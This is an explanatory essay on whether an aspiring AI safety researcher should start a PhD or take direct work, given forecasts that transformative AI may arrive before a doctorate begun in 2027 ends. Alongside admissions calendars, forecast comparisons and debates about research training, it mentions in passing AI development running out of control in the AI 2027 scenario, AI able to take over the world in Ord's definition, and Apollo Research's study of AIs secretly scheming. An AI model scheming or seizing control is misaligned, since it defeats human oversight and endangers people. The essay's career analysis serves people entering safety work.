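# A PhD or direct work: the choice for aspiring AI safety researchers when transformative AI may be near

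## What are the options, and how long does each take?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either because a system pursues aims its makers did not intend or because people use it to do damage. Most of the work is technical. Researchers run experiments on existing models, look inside them for the causes of their behaviour, build tests for dangerous abilities, or prove theorems about systems that don't exist yet. People enter the field in two main ways. Some do a PhD, usually in computer science with a focus on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Others go straight into direct work, meaning paid or funded work on AI safety at a company, nonprofit or government body, or through a fellowship.

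The choice between a PhD and direct work is an unusual career question because many people in AI safety think transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, could arrive while today's students are still in training. A person's timelines are the probabilities they assign to when it will arrive. Timelines count as short here when a large share of the probability falls within about five years, which is less time than most American doctorates take. The other consideration is career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that increase what a person can do later. A PhD and direct work both build career capital, but in different mixtures and at different speeds.

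### The calendar for someone choosing now

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 a student is in the last year of a computer science degree at an American university. She graduates in May 2027, has helped with one machine learning paper, and wants to do AI safety research. To begin a doctorate in autumn 2027, she has to apply almost immediately. She has already missed the University of Maryland's deadline, which *Applying for Admission* lists as 4 December. The final deadlines are 15 December at Stony Brook University (*Graduate Admissions in Computer Science*) and Vanderbilt University (*Computer Science PhD Program*), and 15 January at Georgetown University (*Ph.D. in Computer Science*). If she misses this round, she cannot start at most departments before 2028.

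Applying does not commit her to enrolling. The University of Maryland sends decisions between mid-February and the end of March 2027 and requires an answer by 15 April, the deadline at most American graduate schools. Until then she can also apply for jobs and fellowships, and compare offers in the spring.

Suppose she accepts a place and starts in September 2027. If the course takes five to six years, she finishes in 2032 or 2033, and official statistics point to the later end of that range. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, an office of the US National Science Foundation, surveys new holders of research doctorates every year. Its *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex* gives a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme for people who received a computer science doctorate in 2024. At that pace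 she would finish in May 2033, but half of the graduates took longer.

The same table has larger medians of 6.8 years from the start of graduate school and 8.0 years from the bachelor's degree. These also count earlier master's degrees and years spent elsewhere, so they do not describe someone who goes straight through. The 5.7 years already include a master's degree taken in the same field at the same university. The 5.7-year median covers only people who finished, and they typically began around 2018 and worked through the pandemic, so her pace may differ. NCSES scheduled its next release for 25 September 2026, and the new edition could change the number slightly.

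She may also not get a place on her first attempt. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, says in its review of technical safety careers that applicants may well need to work as research assistants for a year or two first to get the publications and references that admissions committees look for. That would push the end of her doctorate to between 2033 and 2035.

### What a doctoral student does all that time

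American PhD programmes take students straight from a bachelor's degree, and the early part includes some coursework. Stanford University's *PhD Admissions* gives the usual length as five to six years, with very few required courses and an emphasis on research. Stanford has first-year students plan three rotations, which are one-quarter trials with different professors, and settle with a permanent adviser by the middle of spring. The adviser usually pays the student from a grant, suggests the early projects, works on the papers and judges when the thesis is good enough. 80,000 Hours points out that a student's quality of life and how much they learn both depend on the adviser, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether one is choosing well.

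The formal requirements come next. The student takes a qualifying examination to show that she knows one area well enough to do research in it, then presents a thesis proposal, the plan for her dissertation, to a committee of professors. Stanford University requires the examination by the spring of the third year and the proposal by the spring of the fourth. For a student who starts in 2027, those dates are 2030 and 2031. She must also finish her required teaching by the fourth year. Rice University's *Doctor of Philosophy (PhD) Degree in the field of Computer Science* describes a similar sequence, with a project by the end of the third semester, a qualifying examination within seven semesters, and then the proposal and the thesis. The normal length is four to six years. The University of Rochester devotes the first year to breadth, the second to depth and research skills, and the third to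 the committee and the proposal. Its handbook covers years four to seven under one heading, "The Home Stretch", which suggests that the end date can vary by years.

These dates are outer limits, because a student can start research in the first months and publish well before she qualifies, as many in machine learning do.

She will probably pay no tuition. NCSES found that 87 per cent of people who earned computer science doctorates in 2024 had received tuition remission. Most students also live on a stipend, which they earn by teaching or, more often in computing, as research assistants on an adviser's grant. Grants have become less dependable. Nadworny (2026), in *After his university cutbacks, Trump announces $100 million for STEM researchers*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the Trump administration had cancelled or paused more than $11 billion in federal research money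 to universities over two years, and that many institutions had shrunk or closed PhD programmes. The number of new computer science doctoral students fell from 1,714 in 2021 to 1,446 in 2025 at the 63 North American departments that the Computing Research Association follows from year to year.

Immigration rules add another large uncertainty for this field, since 58 per cent of the 2024 computer science graduates held temporary visas. The administration has tried to limit how long a foreign student may stay, as Nadworny reported. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security also proposed a fee of up to $100,000 for each international student whom a college recommends for Optional Practical Training, the scheme that lets graduates on student visas work in their field for up to three years. Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26* reports that colleges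 told the government they could not afford it. The proposal also counts against direct work, because a foreign student who takes a bachelor's degree in 2027 and goes directly to an American safety team would normally rely on the same scheme, about six years sooner.

Doctorates in Britain and continental Europe are shorter, mostly because students do more of their coursework beforehand, usually in a master's degree. They take few courses during the doctorate and finish in three to four years. In Britain most funded students hold a studentship, a grant that covers fees and living costs. In Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the Nordic countries a doctoral student is often an employee, with a salary, a fixed-term contract and a project that the supervisor described in the job advertisement. Vacancies appear throughout the year as money comes in, so the December rush matters less. Some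 programmes are closer to the American model. In the German programme described in the Max Planck Society's *Program Structure*, students take courses and pass a qualifying examination before the dissertation, and assist in teaching two courses.

Doing a PhD in Europe can save two years or more for someone who already has a master's degree. The American student in the example does not have one, so she would need one or two years for a master's and then three or four for the doctorate. She would finish between 2031 and 2033, which would not save her much time.

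### Kinds of direct work

Big AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ safety teams that study the companies' own models, often before release. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research do experimental safety work but don't sell models. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test advanced models and advise officials. Fellowships are funded, mentored research programmes that last from a few months to about a year, and most people use them to get into one of these organisations. Independent researchers choose their own questions and live on grants or savings, with no supervisor unless they find one themselves.

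None of these has a fixed length, so the relevant time is how long it takes to get in, which varies widely. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but expects others to need several years to build skills first, often as software or machine learning engineers at ordinary companies. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Rogers-Smith, 2022), a guide to research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, describes a rough test that DeepMind then used for research engineers. The test was whether an applicant could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, or two to three months of full-time work. AI systems can now write much of the code, so passing this test is probably weaker evidence of skill than it was.

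For the student of December 2026, the routes compare as follows.

| Route | Begins | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| American doctorate straight after the bachelor's degree | Autumn 2027 | 2032 or 2033 |
| American doctorate after one or two years as a research assistant | Autumn 2028 or 2029 | 2033 to 2035 |
| European doctorate after a master's degree | Master's in autumn 2027, doctorate in 2028 or 2029 | 2031 to 2033 |
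| Fellowship | During 2027, if she wins a place | A few months to about a year later |
| Job on a safety team | From summer 2027, if a team hires her | Open |

### Leads and contributors

Much of the disagreement about doctorates concerns research leads, who generate, select and direct research ideas. Research contributors carry out research that others have chosen, often as engineers. In Rogers-Smith's account, leads add value "primarily by choosing and leading good research projects", and contributors by executing projects quickly. The roles overlap in practice, because a lead who cannot run an experiment will choose badly, and a contributor makes small choices about direction every day. Some employers distinguish the roles by job title (DeepMind had Research Scientists and Research Engineers), while others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, called everybody a Member of Technical Staff.

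Few people defend a PhD as the quickest preparation for contributors. 80,000 Hours thinks that working as a software or machine learning engineer is often better training, and Rogers-Smith calls academia a generally poor place to learn machine learning engineering, because fellow students are rarely excellent engineers and advisers seldom invest in teaching it. For leads, both sources treat the PhD as the default path because it gives years of practice in setting and pursuing one's own research agenda. They also agree that contributors can become leads without a PhD. So the student's choice depends partly on which role she could become good at, and she may not know that yet.

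In the forum post *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, a master's student in artificial intelligence at the University of Amsterdam describes the same problem. The student had planned to do a PhD of four to five years and then become a research scientist, but began to consider engineering after coming to think there was an even chance of human-level AI within 15 years. The student thought the choice depended on personal fit, on whether engineers or researchers would be more valuable in the last years before human-level AI, and on how being an engineer in one year compares with being a researcher in five or six. The last comparison is the hardest, because it weighs a smaller contribution soon against a possibly larger one that may come too late.

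### A delay, or a first job?

People who argue about this choice tend to hold one of two simple views. One is that a PhD is a delay, in which the student contributes nothing until 2033 and then begins the career she could have begun in 2027.

Doctoral students do research before they graduate, so a PhD doesn't simply delay their contribution by six years. 80,000 Hours argues that with a good mentor, a good environment and a good topic, their work could match or beat what they would have done in a job at the same age. It gives no data for this judgement, which depends heavily on those conditions. New employees also spend their first couple of years learning. A PhD may also lead to a different career, which might be better or worse, if the student would have become a contributor without the doctorate and a lead with it.

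The other view, that a PhD is an entry-level research job with a low salary and a certificate at the end, is closer to the truth in the later years than in the early ones, when courses, rotations, teaching and examinations take up a good part of the week. It also overlooks that a safety team hires people to work on safety, while a doctoral student needs a topic that her adviser can fund and finds interesting, that reviewers will publish and that will add up to a thesis. That topic may or may not be safety. Rogers-Smith even tells beginners who want research experience not to worry whether their first projects help with alignment, because good supervision matters more at that stage. That may be sound advice about training, but it implies that the projects that train a researcher best may not be the ones that help with safety.

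Whether a PhD delays a student's contribution to AI safety depends on the offer. If she joins an adviser who works on AI safety and starts a project in the spring of 2028, she could have done about five years of relevant research by 2033, some of it as good as what she would have done on a company team. If the only adviser who will take her works on computer graphics, she may become an excellent researcher, but she will contribute nothing to AI safety until she graduates.

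## How likely is transformative AI before a doctorate begun in 2027 ends?

A student choosing between an American doctorate and direct work needs to know how likely transformative AI is to arrive before she would finish, in 2032 or 2033. The end of 2032 is a convenient cut-off. Forecasters rarely give this probability, and most instead publish a median year for an event they define themselves. Their definitions vary so much that two people who expect much the same future can give very different dates.

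### Why a median is not a date

In an interview on 2 July 2026, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about risks to humanity's survival, gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, meaning he thinks it is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. His 80 per cent interval ran from roughly three years to more than a hundred. If the interval leaves out 10 per cent at each end, Ord puts about a 10 per cent chance on arrival by mid-2029 and 50 per cent by 2038. A straight line between those two points gives about 25 per cent by the end of 2032. Ord's forecast is one of the slower ones among people who worry about AI, but a student who shares it should still think there is about a one in four chance that transformative AI arrives before she graduates.

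The median also differs from the most likely year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in *AI 2027* in which AI development runs out of control around 2027, and many readers took the title as their prediction. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median is later because transformative AI can't arrive before today but could be many decades away, and the long tail of late dates pulls the median past the most likely year.

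### The forecasts on one scale

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has the shortest timeline of the detailed forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The chance that it will arrive before 2033 must be higher, because that period includes five more years.

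Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that AI research is automated by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent, according to Qureshi, who interviewed Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours in May 2026. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has a slower forecast. His Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* gives a 25 per cent chance by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045 for AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. A straight line between the first two points gives a little over 40 per cent by the end of 2032.

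Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from the public. On 26 July 2026, its median forecast for "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a handful of tests, was August 2028. Its median for the first general AI system, which must also direct a robot to assemble a model car, was October 2032. The second median implies a slightly more than 50 per cent chance of such a system by the end of 2032.

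AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Their combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A straight line between those two points gives about 20 per cent by the end of 2032.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80 per cent chance. The superforecasters' median was 2047 on the same assumption. The panel's definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no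 more than five times the human cost. Together, the panel's figures imply a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The chance by the end of 2032 must be lower, but a closer figure can't be worked out from the median alone.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Condition | Chance before the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Higher than 35 to 65 per cent, their range for before 2028 |
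| Jack Clark, reported by Qureshi | May 2026 | Automated AI research | None stated | At least 60 per cent, his figure for the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system, including a robotics test | None | Slightly over 50 per cent |
| Astral Codex Ten | Undated | AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs | None stated | A little over 40 per cent (interpolated) |
| Toby Ord | July 2026 | AI able to take over the world, with science moving at least twice as fast | None stated | About 25 per cent (interpolated) |
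| AI Impacts survey | Autumn 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than workers at every task | Science continues without disruption | About 20 per cent (interpolated) |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, reported by Lee | April to May 2026 | AI above the 90th percentile on 90 per cent of non-physical work | Arrival before 2100 | Median only (2050); below 40 per cent without the condition |

### Why the numbers differ

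Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differences in the event being predicted. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform workers at every task, but 2116 for when every occupation could be fully automated, although the two events sound almost the same. Other forecasts don't define the event. Lee points out that the investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report 2026* with the prediction "AGI 2027" but never defined AGI, which will make it hard to judge a year later whether he was right.

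Most of the events are also AI abilities, whereas the transformative AI that matters for this choice is a change in the world. Alexander uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between AI being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap is under three years and a 50 per cent chance that it is under ten. On his estimates, the economy could still look fairly familiar in 2033 even if AI had been able to do those jobs for several years.

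That matters less to a safety researcher than it might seem, because she has to do her work before dangerous systems exist. Ord chose his definition to mark the deadline for solving alignment. A superhuman AI researcher could make her work less useful even earlier if companies no longer needed people to do it.

The forecasters also have different incentives and habits. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, but he gave no probability and has acknowledged using some urgent language to get governments' attention. People who expect AI to arrive soon are also more likely to spend their careers forecasting it. Superforecasters are more detached, but their recent record on AI is poor. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026)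 compared earlier forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to move the Forecasting Research Institute's dates earlier, but weaker evidence about how much earlier, because someone can be wrong about next year's test scores and right that the last steps to AGI will be slow.

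### How forecasts have moved

Forecasts have moved in both directions since 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had moved his median for an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving AI) from 2027 to 2028 before it came out. His co-author Eli Lifland moved his median for AI better than top experts from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 by November, after he and his colleagues corrected their model and saw evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down.

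Forecasts then shortened. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described their timelines as only slightly shorter. A reader commented on the AI Futures Project site, however, that Kokotajlo had lowered his chance of top-expert AI by the end of 2027 from 25 to 23 per cent. Less than three months later the group gave a range of 35 to 65 per cent for the same event, and Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

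Others shortened their forecasts in the same months. Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he suggested around 2030. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel thought earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and now thinks AI might match the best human researchers within a couple of months.

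Forecasts have recently moved mostly towards earlier dates, but that is no reason for a student to subtract another year or two in advance, because a forecaster who could predict that next year's evidence would shorten her timelines should shorten them now. Any single median deserves little confidence, given how much forecasts swing. Lifland's median moved four years later and then several years earlier within 20 months.

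### The evidence for short and long timelines

The November revisions are based largely on one investigation. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent staff to work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed researchers and examined data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself causes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. It also saw no significant obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding.

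If better AI speeds up AI research, that research will produce better AI sooner, and progress could keep accelerating. This feedback is the main reason some people expect transformative AI within a year or two rather than a decade.

The measurement has several weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central judgements. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the data, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that it had measured tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. The estimate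 could also be too low if automating more research tasks speeds progress up further.

Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from METR's findings in several ways, and most of the results fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. Most of the methods depend on the same company's test scores, staff surveys or records of what its AI does, so the results could agree and still be wrong for the same reason. Some people who accept METR's findings don't accept these dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, though he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one appeared by the end of 2028.

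People with longer timelines look at what AI does in ordinary work. A common measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR's tests show it growing very quickly. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trends with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google, and found that AI handled far shorter tasks there than the tests suggest. At an 80 per cent success rate, OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would have predicted. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

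Naam and METR could both be right, because AI may be improving very quickly on tasks with a clear goal and much more slowly on messy ones. The main question is how much of AI research consists of tasks with a clear goal. Ord thinks that if it is mainly making small changes and checking which ones help, progress could become explosive. If it depends on choosing good questions or inventing new concepts, he thinks current systems haven't shown the necessary ability. He adds that recent gains are concentrated in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a system can check its answer and try again, and that spending on computing can't keep growing at the same rate. METR's evidence doesn't settle this. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion as saying that AI can't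 yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

It is also unclear how long a time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in August. They were unsure whether any finite length would be enough.

For a student choosing in December 2026, about 50 per cent is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that AI could do most knowledge work by the end of 2032, if nobody slows development. The chance that such AI will have transformed the economy by then is lower. To defend an estimate of 10 per cent, she would have to explain why even the slower forecasts here that allow an estimate, all made before METR's report, were too high. An estimate of 90 per cent depends heavily on extrapolations from one company's data. Anything from about 30 to 70 per cent is defensible, so it would help her to check whether her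 decision changes within that range.

### What a deliberate slowdown would change

Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. A student needs a forecast that allows for such a slowdown, because one could happen.

A slowdown is more plausible than it was a year ago, though the calls and proposals so far have not produced a binding limit. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading companies to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Rodriguez mentions several proposals in Congress to slow the most advanced AI and ban automated AI research. By late November, OpenAI had also proposed a measure of how well its models learn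 from text, which companies could use to pace themselves, as thezvi reported in *AI #196*.

A possible slowdown can lower her probability by a little or a lot, but even a fairly likely one may leave it above one half. For illustration, suppose she thinks transformative AI has a 70 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2032 without a serious slowdown and a 30 per cent chance with one. If she puts the chance of a serious slowdown at 30 per cent, her overall probability of arrival is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30, or 58 per cent.

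The length of the slowdown matters as much as its likelihood. If transformative AI would otherwise arrive in 2028, a two-year pause moves it to about 2030, midway through her doctorate. She would need a delay of about five years to finish. Ord, who favours a moratorium with no automatic end, warns that computing power could accumulate while the limit holds and that many developers could advance to just below it, ready to race once it lifts. He also thinks a long moratorium could become normal and easier to maintain, which would give her much more time than the forecasts suggest.

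## What does a doctorate teach, and can a job or fellowship teach it?

A student who thinks transformative AI may arrive before 2033 needs a good reason to spend the years until then on a PhD. The usual reason is training, and its strength depends on the role she wants. Contributors can learn most of what they need at a company, but people in AI safety disagree about whether anyone can reliably learn to lead research outside a university.

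### The case for learning it in a PhD

Adam Gleave argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that a PhD should be the default for most people who want to become research leads. He has a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, has worked at Google DeepMind, and founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tries to start new lines of alignment research.

Gleave argues that few people can develop a convincing research agenda, meaning a connected set of questions that could occupy several researchers for years. Someone who can do this can also supervise junior researchers or start an organisation, so each additional research lead makes other people more useful. He admits that new agendas would add little if the existing approaches to AI safety are more or less sufficient, because the field would then mainly need people to carry them out on a larger scale.

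Research leads need to judge which ideas deserve months of work, an ability often called research taste. They also need to be competent programmers or mathematicians, and Gleave thinks that people who try to be only "ideas people" in a technical field rarely succeed. A fast engineer can try more ideas but still has to learn something from each attempt.

Gleave thinks students learn to judge research ideas much faster with a mentor. A student who works alone and needs six months to find out whether an idea works will have tested ten ideas after five years. An experienced researcher can often see at once that an idea is unpromising and explain why. A student who brings one new idea to a weekly meeting, 45 weeks a year, would get roughly 225 judgements over five years.

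These judgements are less reliable than real results, because the mentor is only predicting what would happen. A student who learns to copy one adviser will also copy that adviser's mistakes. Gleave therefore suggests learning to predict what several good researchers, including other professors, postdocs and senior students, would think of a project. He considers it a good sign when a student's judgement starts to differ from her adviser's.

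Gleave considers professors in top departments, who have more than ten years of research experience, comparable to senior team leaders at the best companies. They have some reason to help their students, because a student who does well improves the adviser's reputation. Students usually have funding for three to five years, which is long enough to try two or more risky research agendas. They also learn to write papers and defend them to people who don't already agree. Gleave concedes that many students waste this freedom on low-risk, incremental projects.

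He finds the alternatives worse for this purpose. Independent researchers can choose their own topics, but most have no mentor. He thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and that a few comments on a document every three months aren't enough. Working alone is less of a disadvantage in areas with quick experiments, such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. In companies, managers often choose the projects, so a contributor may get little practice choosing them. Nonprofits may also have fixed agendas, and their more junior staff may not be able to mentor well.

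Gleave adds that most research leads at AI companies seem to have PhDs. This is weak evidence that the PhD made them leads, because universities admit people who are already promising researchers, and for a long time a PhD was the normal way into machine learning research. According to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by a researcher who left his doctorate, the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. Their careers show that a PhD isn't necessary, but two cases are too few to estimate how often people succeed without one.

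### Engineering and method

Like 80,000 Hours and Rogers-Smith, Gleave thinks people learn engineering faster on a great team than in a PhD. He adds that a PhD is not the best preparation for most roles in AI safety.

He also thinks a future lead may benefit from a year or two of this work first. In many well-run university labs, new doctoral students begin as apprentices to senior students or postdocs before choosing their own projects. A student who arrives with good engineering skills could skip some of that stage. A job can therefore help prepare the student graduating in May 2027 for a PhD, provided she can publish there and someone will write her a strong reference.

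A PhD can also teach habits of careful experiment. In a discussion under his post, Gleave says he thinks any PhD, even under a mediocre adviser, will teach students to compare results with a baseline, run experiments several times with different random seeds, and report confidence intervals. He often finds these habits missing from safety research by people who have neither done a PhD nor had close mentoring.

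These habits can keep a company from adopting a safety method that does nothing. Suppose a researcher trains a model with a new safety method, and it gives harmful answers to 9 per cent of her test questions. She needs a baseline, such as the same model after ordinary training. If the baseline gives harmful answers to 10 per cent, her method seems to help slightly. But training involves random choices, which depend on a number called the seed. If five runs of her method with different seeds give results between 6 and 13 per cent, the one-point improvement could easily be luck. A confidence interval shows readers how uncertain her average is.

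A careful mentor at a company or in a fellowship could probably teach all three habits in a few weeks, since none of them requires a university. Gleave's comparison is with people who lack both a PhD and close mentoring, so his observation is a better argument against learning alone than for a five-year doctorate.

### Learning what matters for safety

For this student, the most important gap in a PhD is that she may never learn to judge whether her research matters. Gleave says a PhD is excellent training in predicting whether a project will work, but by default does very little to teach students to judge whether a successful result would make AI safer. He makes an exception for departments where other students or professors care about alignment.

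Predicting which methods will work and judging whether the results will be useful are different kinds of research taste. A student might become very good at predicting which methods will reveal a concept inside a small language model, but never ask whether anyone could use the answer to decide if a large model is safe to release. Reviewers may accept her papers anyway, so after five years she could still have learned very little about judging usefulness.

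Gleave suggests filling the gap with safety conferences, internships at nonprofits or company safety teams, and visits to places where many safety researchers work, mostly around San Francisco and in London. He also recommends a reading group in which one student explains and defends another researcher's agenda before the rest criticise it. This gives students practice at judging agendas without the embarrassment of hearing friends attack their own. *How to do a PhD in AI Safety* advises students to set aside at least a day to draft their own research agenda and then keep revising it.

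Someone in a safety job or fellowship has an advantage in learning to choose research problems, because her colleagues already discuss which ones matter. But she may not learn to choose if her manager has already decided what the team will do, because she can know the reason for a project without having had to work it out herself.

### When the adviser is the problem

Some people who replied to Gleave thought he was too generous to universities. One objected that many PhD students learn bad research methods and bad ways to draw conclusions from data. The commenter also thought that some labs encourage fraud, teach people to write in a way that sounds clever but hides the meaning, and make researchers possessive about ideas. In the commenter's view, almost any other job would better prepare a student who can't find an honest adviser who does good research.

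Gleave agrees that such labs exist and that students should avoid them. He recommends reading the adviser's papers closely and asking current students hard questions before accepting an offer. But he disagrees that a flawed adviser makes a PhD worse than almost any other job. Students also learn from classes, labmates, postdocs and peer review, and he has seen many people with such advisers become good researchers. He admits that he can't tell how they would have done elsewhere, and that the universities may have picked able people.

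One commenter replied that advisers have little incentive to put much effort into training students, and that many don't. This seems to conflict with Gleave's claim that an adviser benefits when students succeed, but both can be true. An adviser who needs a paper for the next grant benefits if a student runs the experiments well. Teaching the student to choose better experiments takes longer, and the benefit may only appear after she has left.

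A commenter who had done a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience gave the most pessimistic estimate. He thought that PhD students usually spend less than 1 per cent of their time learning to develop and evaluate research programmes, and that most advisers are too stressed to train anyone properly. This is one person's guess about a different field, but 1 per cent of a 45-hour week is about half an hour, roughly the length of a short meeting with an adviser. Even in a good PhD, students may spend only a small part of the week practising how to judge research agendas, and much more of it coding and writing.

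That makes the alternatives look more plausible, since a job could teach the skill of choosing ideas without being mostly about choosing them. It has to include some regular time for an experienced researcher to discuss the employee's own ideas. According to the replies, some company employees get this. One person who joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree described getting mentoring from a manager, seeking advice from many other researchers, and spending substantial time on their own research directions. This person had published papers before joining and warned that the case was unusual.

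Another commenter guessed that five years as a research engineer would teach research skills about as well as most PhDs, perhaps somewhat better. They also had a vague sense that engineers at DeepMind had learned less about research than engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic. Someone else, who knew Google and DeepMind through friends, doubted that their incentives and organisation were suited to training researchers from scratch. These are impressions of companies that have changed quickly, so a student should ask about the team they would join.

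### The case against the PhD as a learning environment

Jan Wehner had published *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* by March 2026, after leaving a doctorate in Germany. His project was relevant to safety, so his complaints don't come from being stuck with an irrelevant topic. He was studying how to find concepts inside language models and use them to change the models' behaviour, according to *Jan Wehner*, a profile by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

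Wehner thinks that quick feedback is the most important condition for learning, and that PhD students often don't get it. A project can last months or years, and the student may learn only long afterwards whether reviewers will accept it or anyone will use it. She may work mostly alone and see her supervisor once a week, and the supervisor may not be an expert in her topic. At a company or nonprofit she would usually talk more often with a manager and a team. He adds that the quality of the mentor matters more than any of this.

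Gleave treats a weekly meeting as fast feedback because he is comparing the doctoral student with someone who works alone for six months. Wehner treats it as slow because the comparison there is with an employee who can ask a colleague the same afternoon. They are also thinking of different kinds of feedback. An engineer can find out within hours that her code is wrong without learning whether the experiment was a good idea, while a doctoral student can discuss the idea with a professor but may be stuck on the code for a week.

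Wehner agrees with Gleave about research taste. He thinks the best reason to do a PhD is that students can have ideas, watch them fail and gradually get better at judging them, which they wouldn't learn if a boss always told them what to do. But he warns that some doctoral students have much less freedom than they expect. Some professors hire a student for one project because they have a grant for it, and some supervise every detail. Even a relaxed adviser can prevent a good project by disliking the idea. Limited freedom is a particular risk in European PhDs that a supervisor advertises as a job with a project attached.

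Wehner bases the essay on his own experience and on advice from other people, and he says he is less sure that it applies outside Germany. His later career doesn't settle the question either. According to his staff profile, IAPS's *Jan Wehner*, he became a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI and then joined the research staff of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. MATS's *Jan Wehner* now also lists him as a mentor in MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs beginners with established researchers. He reached these positions without finishing his doctorate, but he had published research on language models as a doctoral candidate, so those years probably helped him.

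Marius Hobhahn's experience in Germany was much better. He did a PhD in machine learning at Tübingen from 2020 to 2023 and went on to found Apollo Research, which studies the risk of AIs scheming, or secretly pursuing their own aims. In *Meet our Alumnus*, an interview published by the Tübingen AI Center, he praises the talks and seminars and his access to leading professors, postdocs and other students. This was his own centre, so the interview was unlikely to include much criticism. His thesis was on Bayesian machine learning, which deals with uncertainty, rather than on safety, but he still moved into safety soon afterwards.

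### What studies of scientific mentoring add

The experiences of Gleave, Wehner and Hobhahn can't show how much was due to the training and how much to the person. Two studies of other sciences are more serious attempts to separate these effects.

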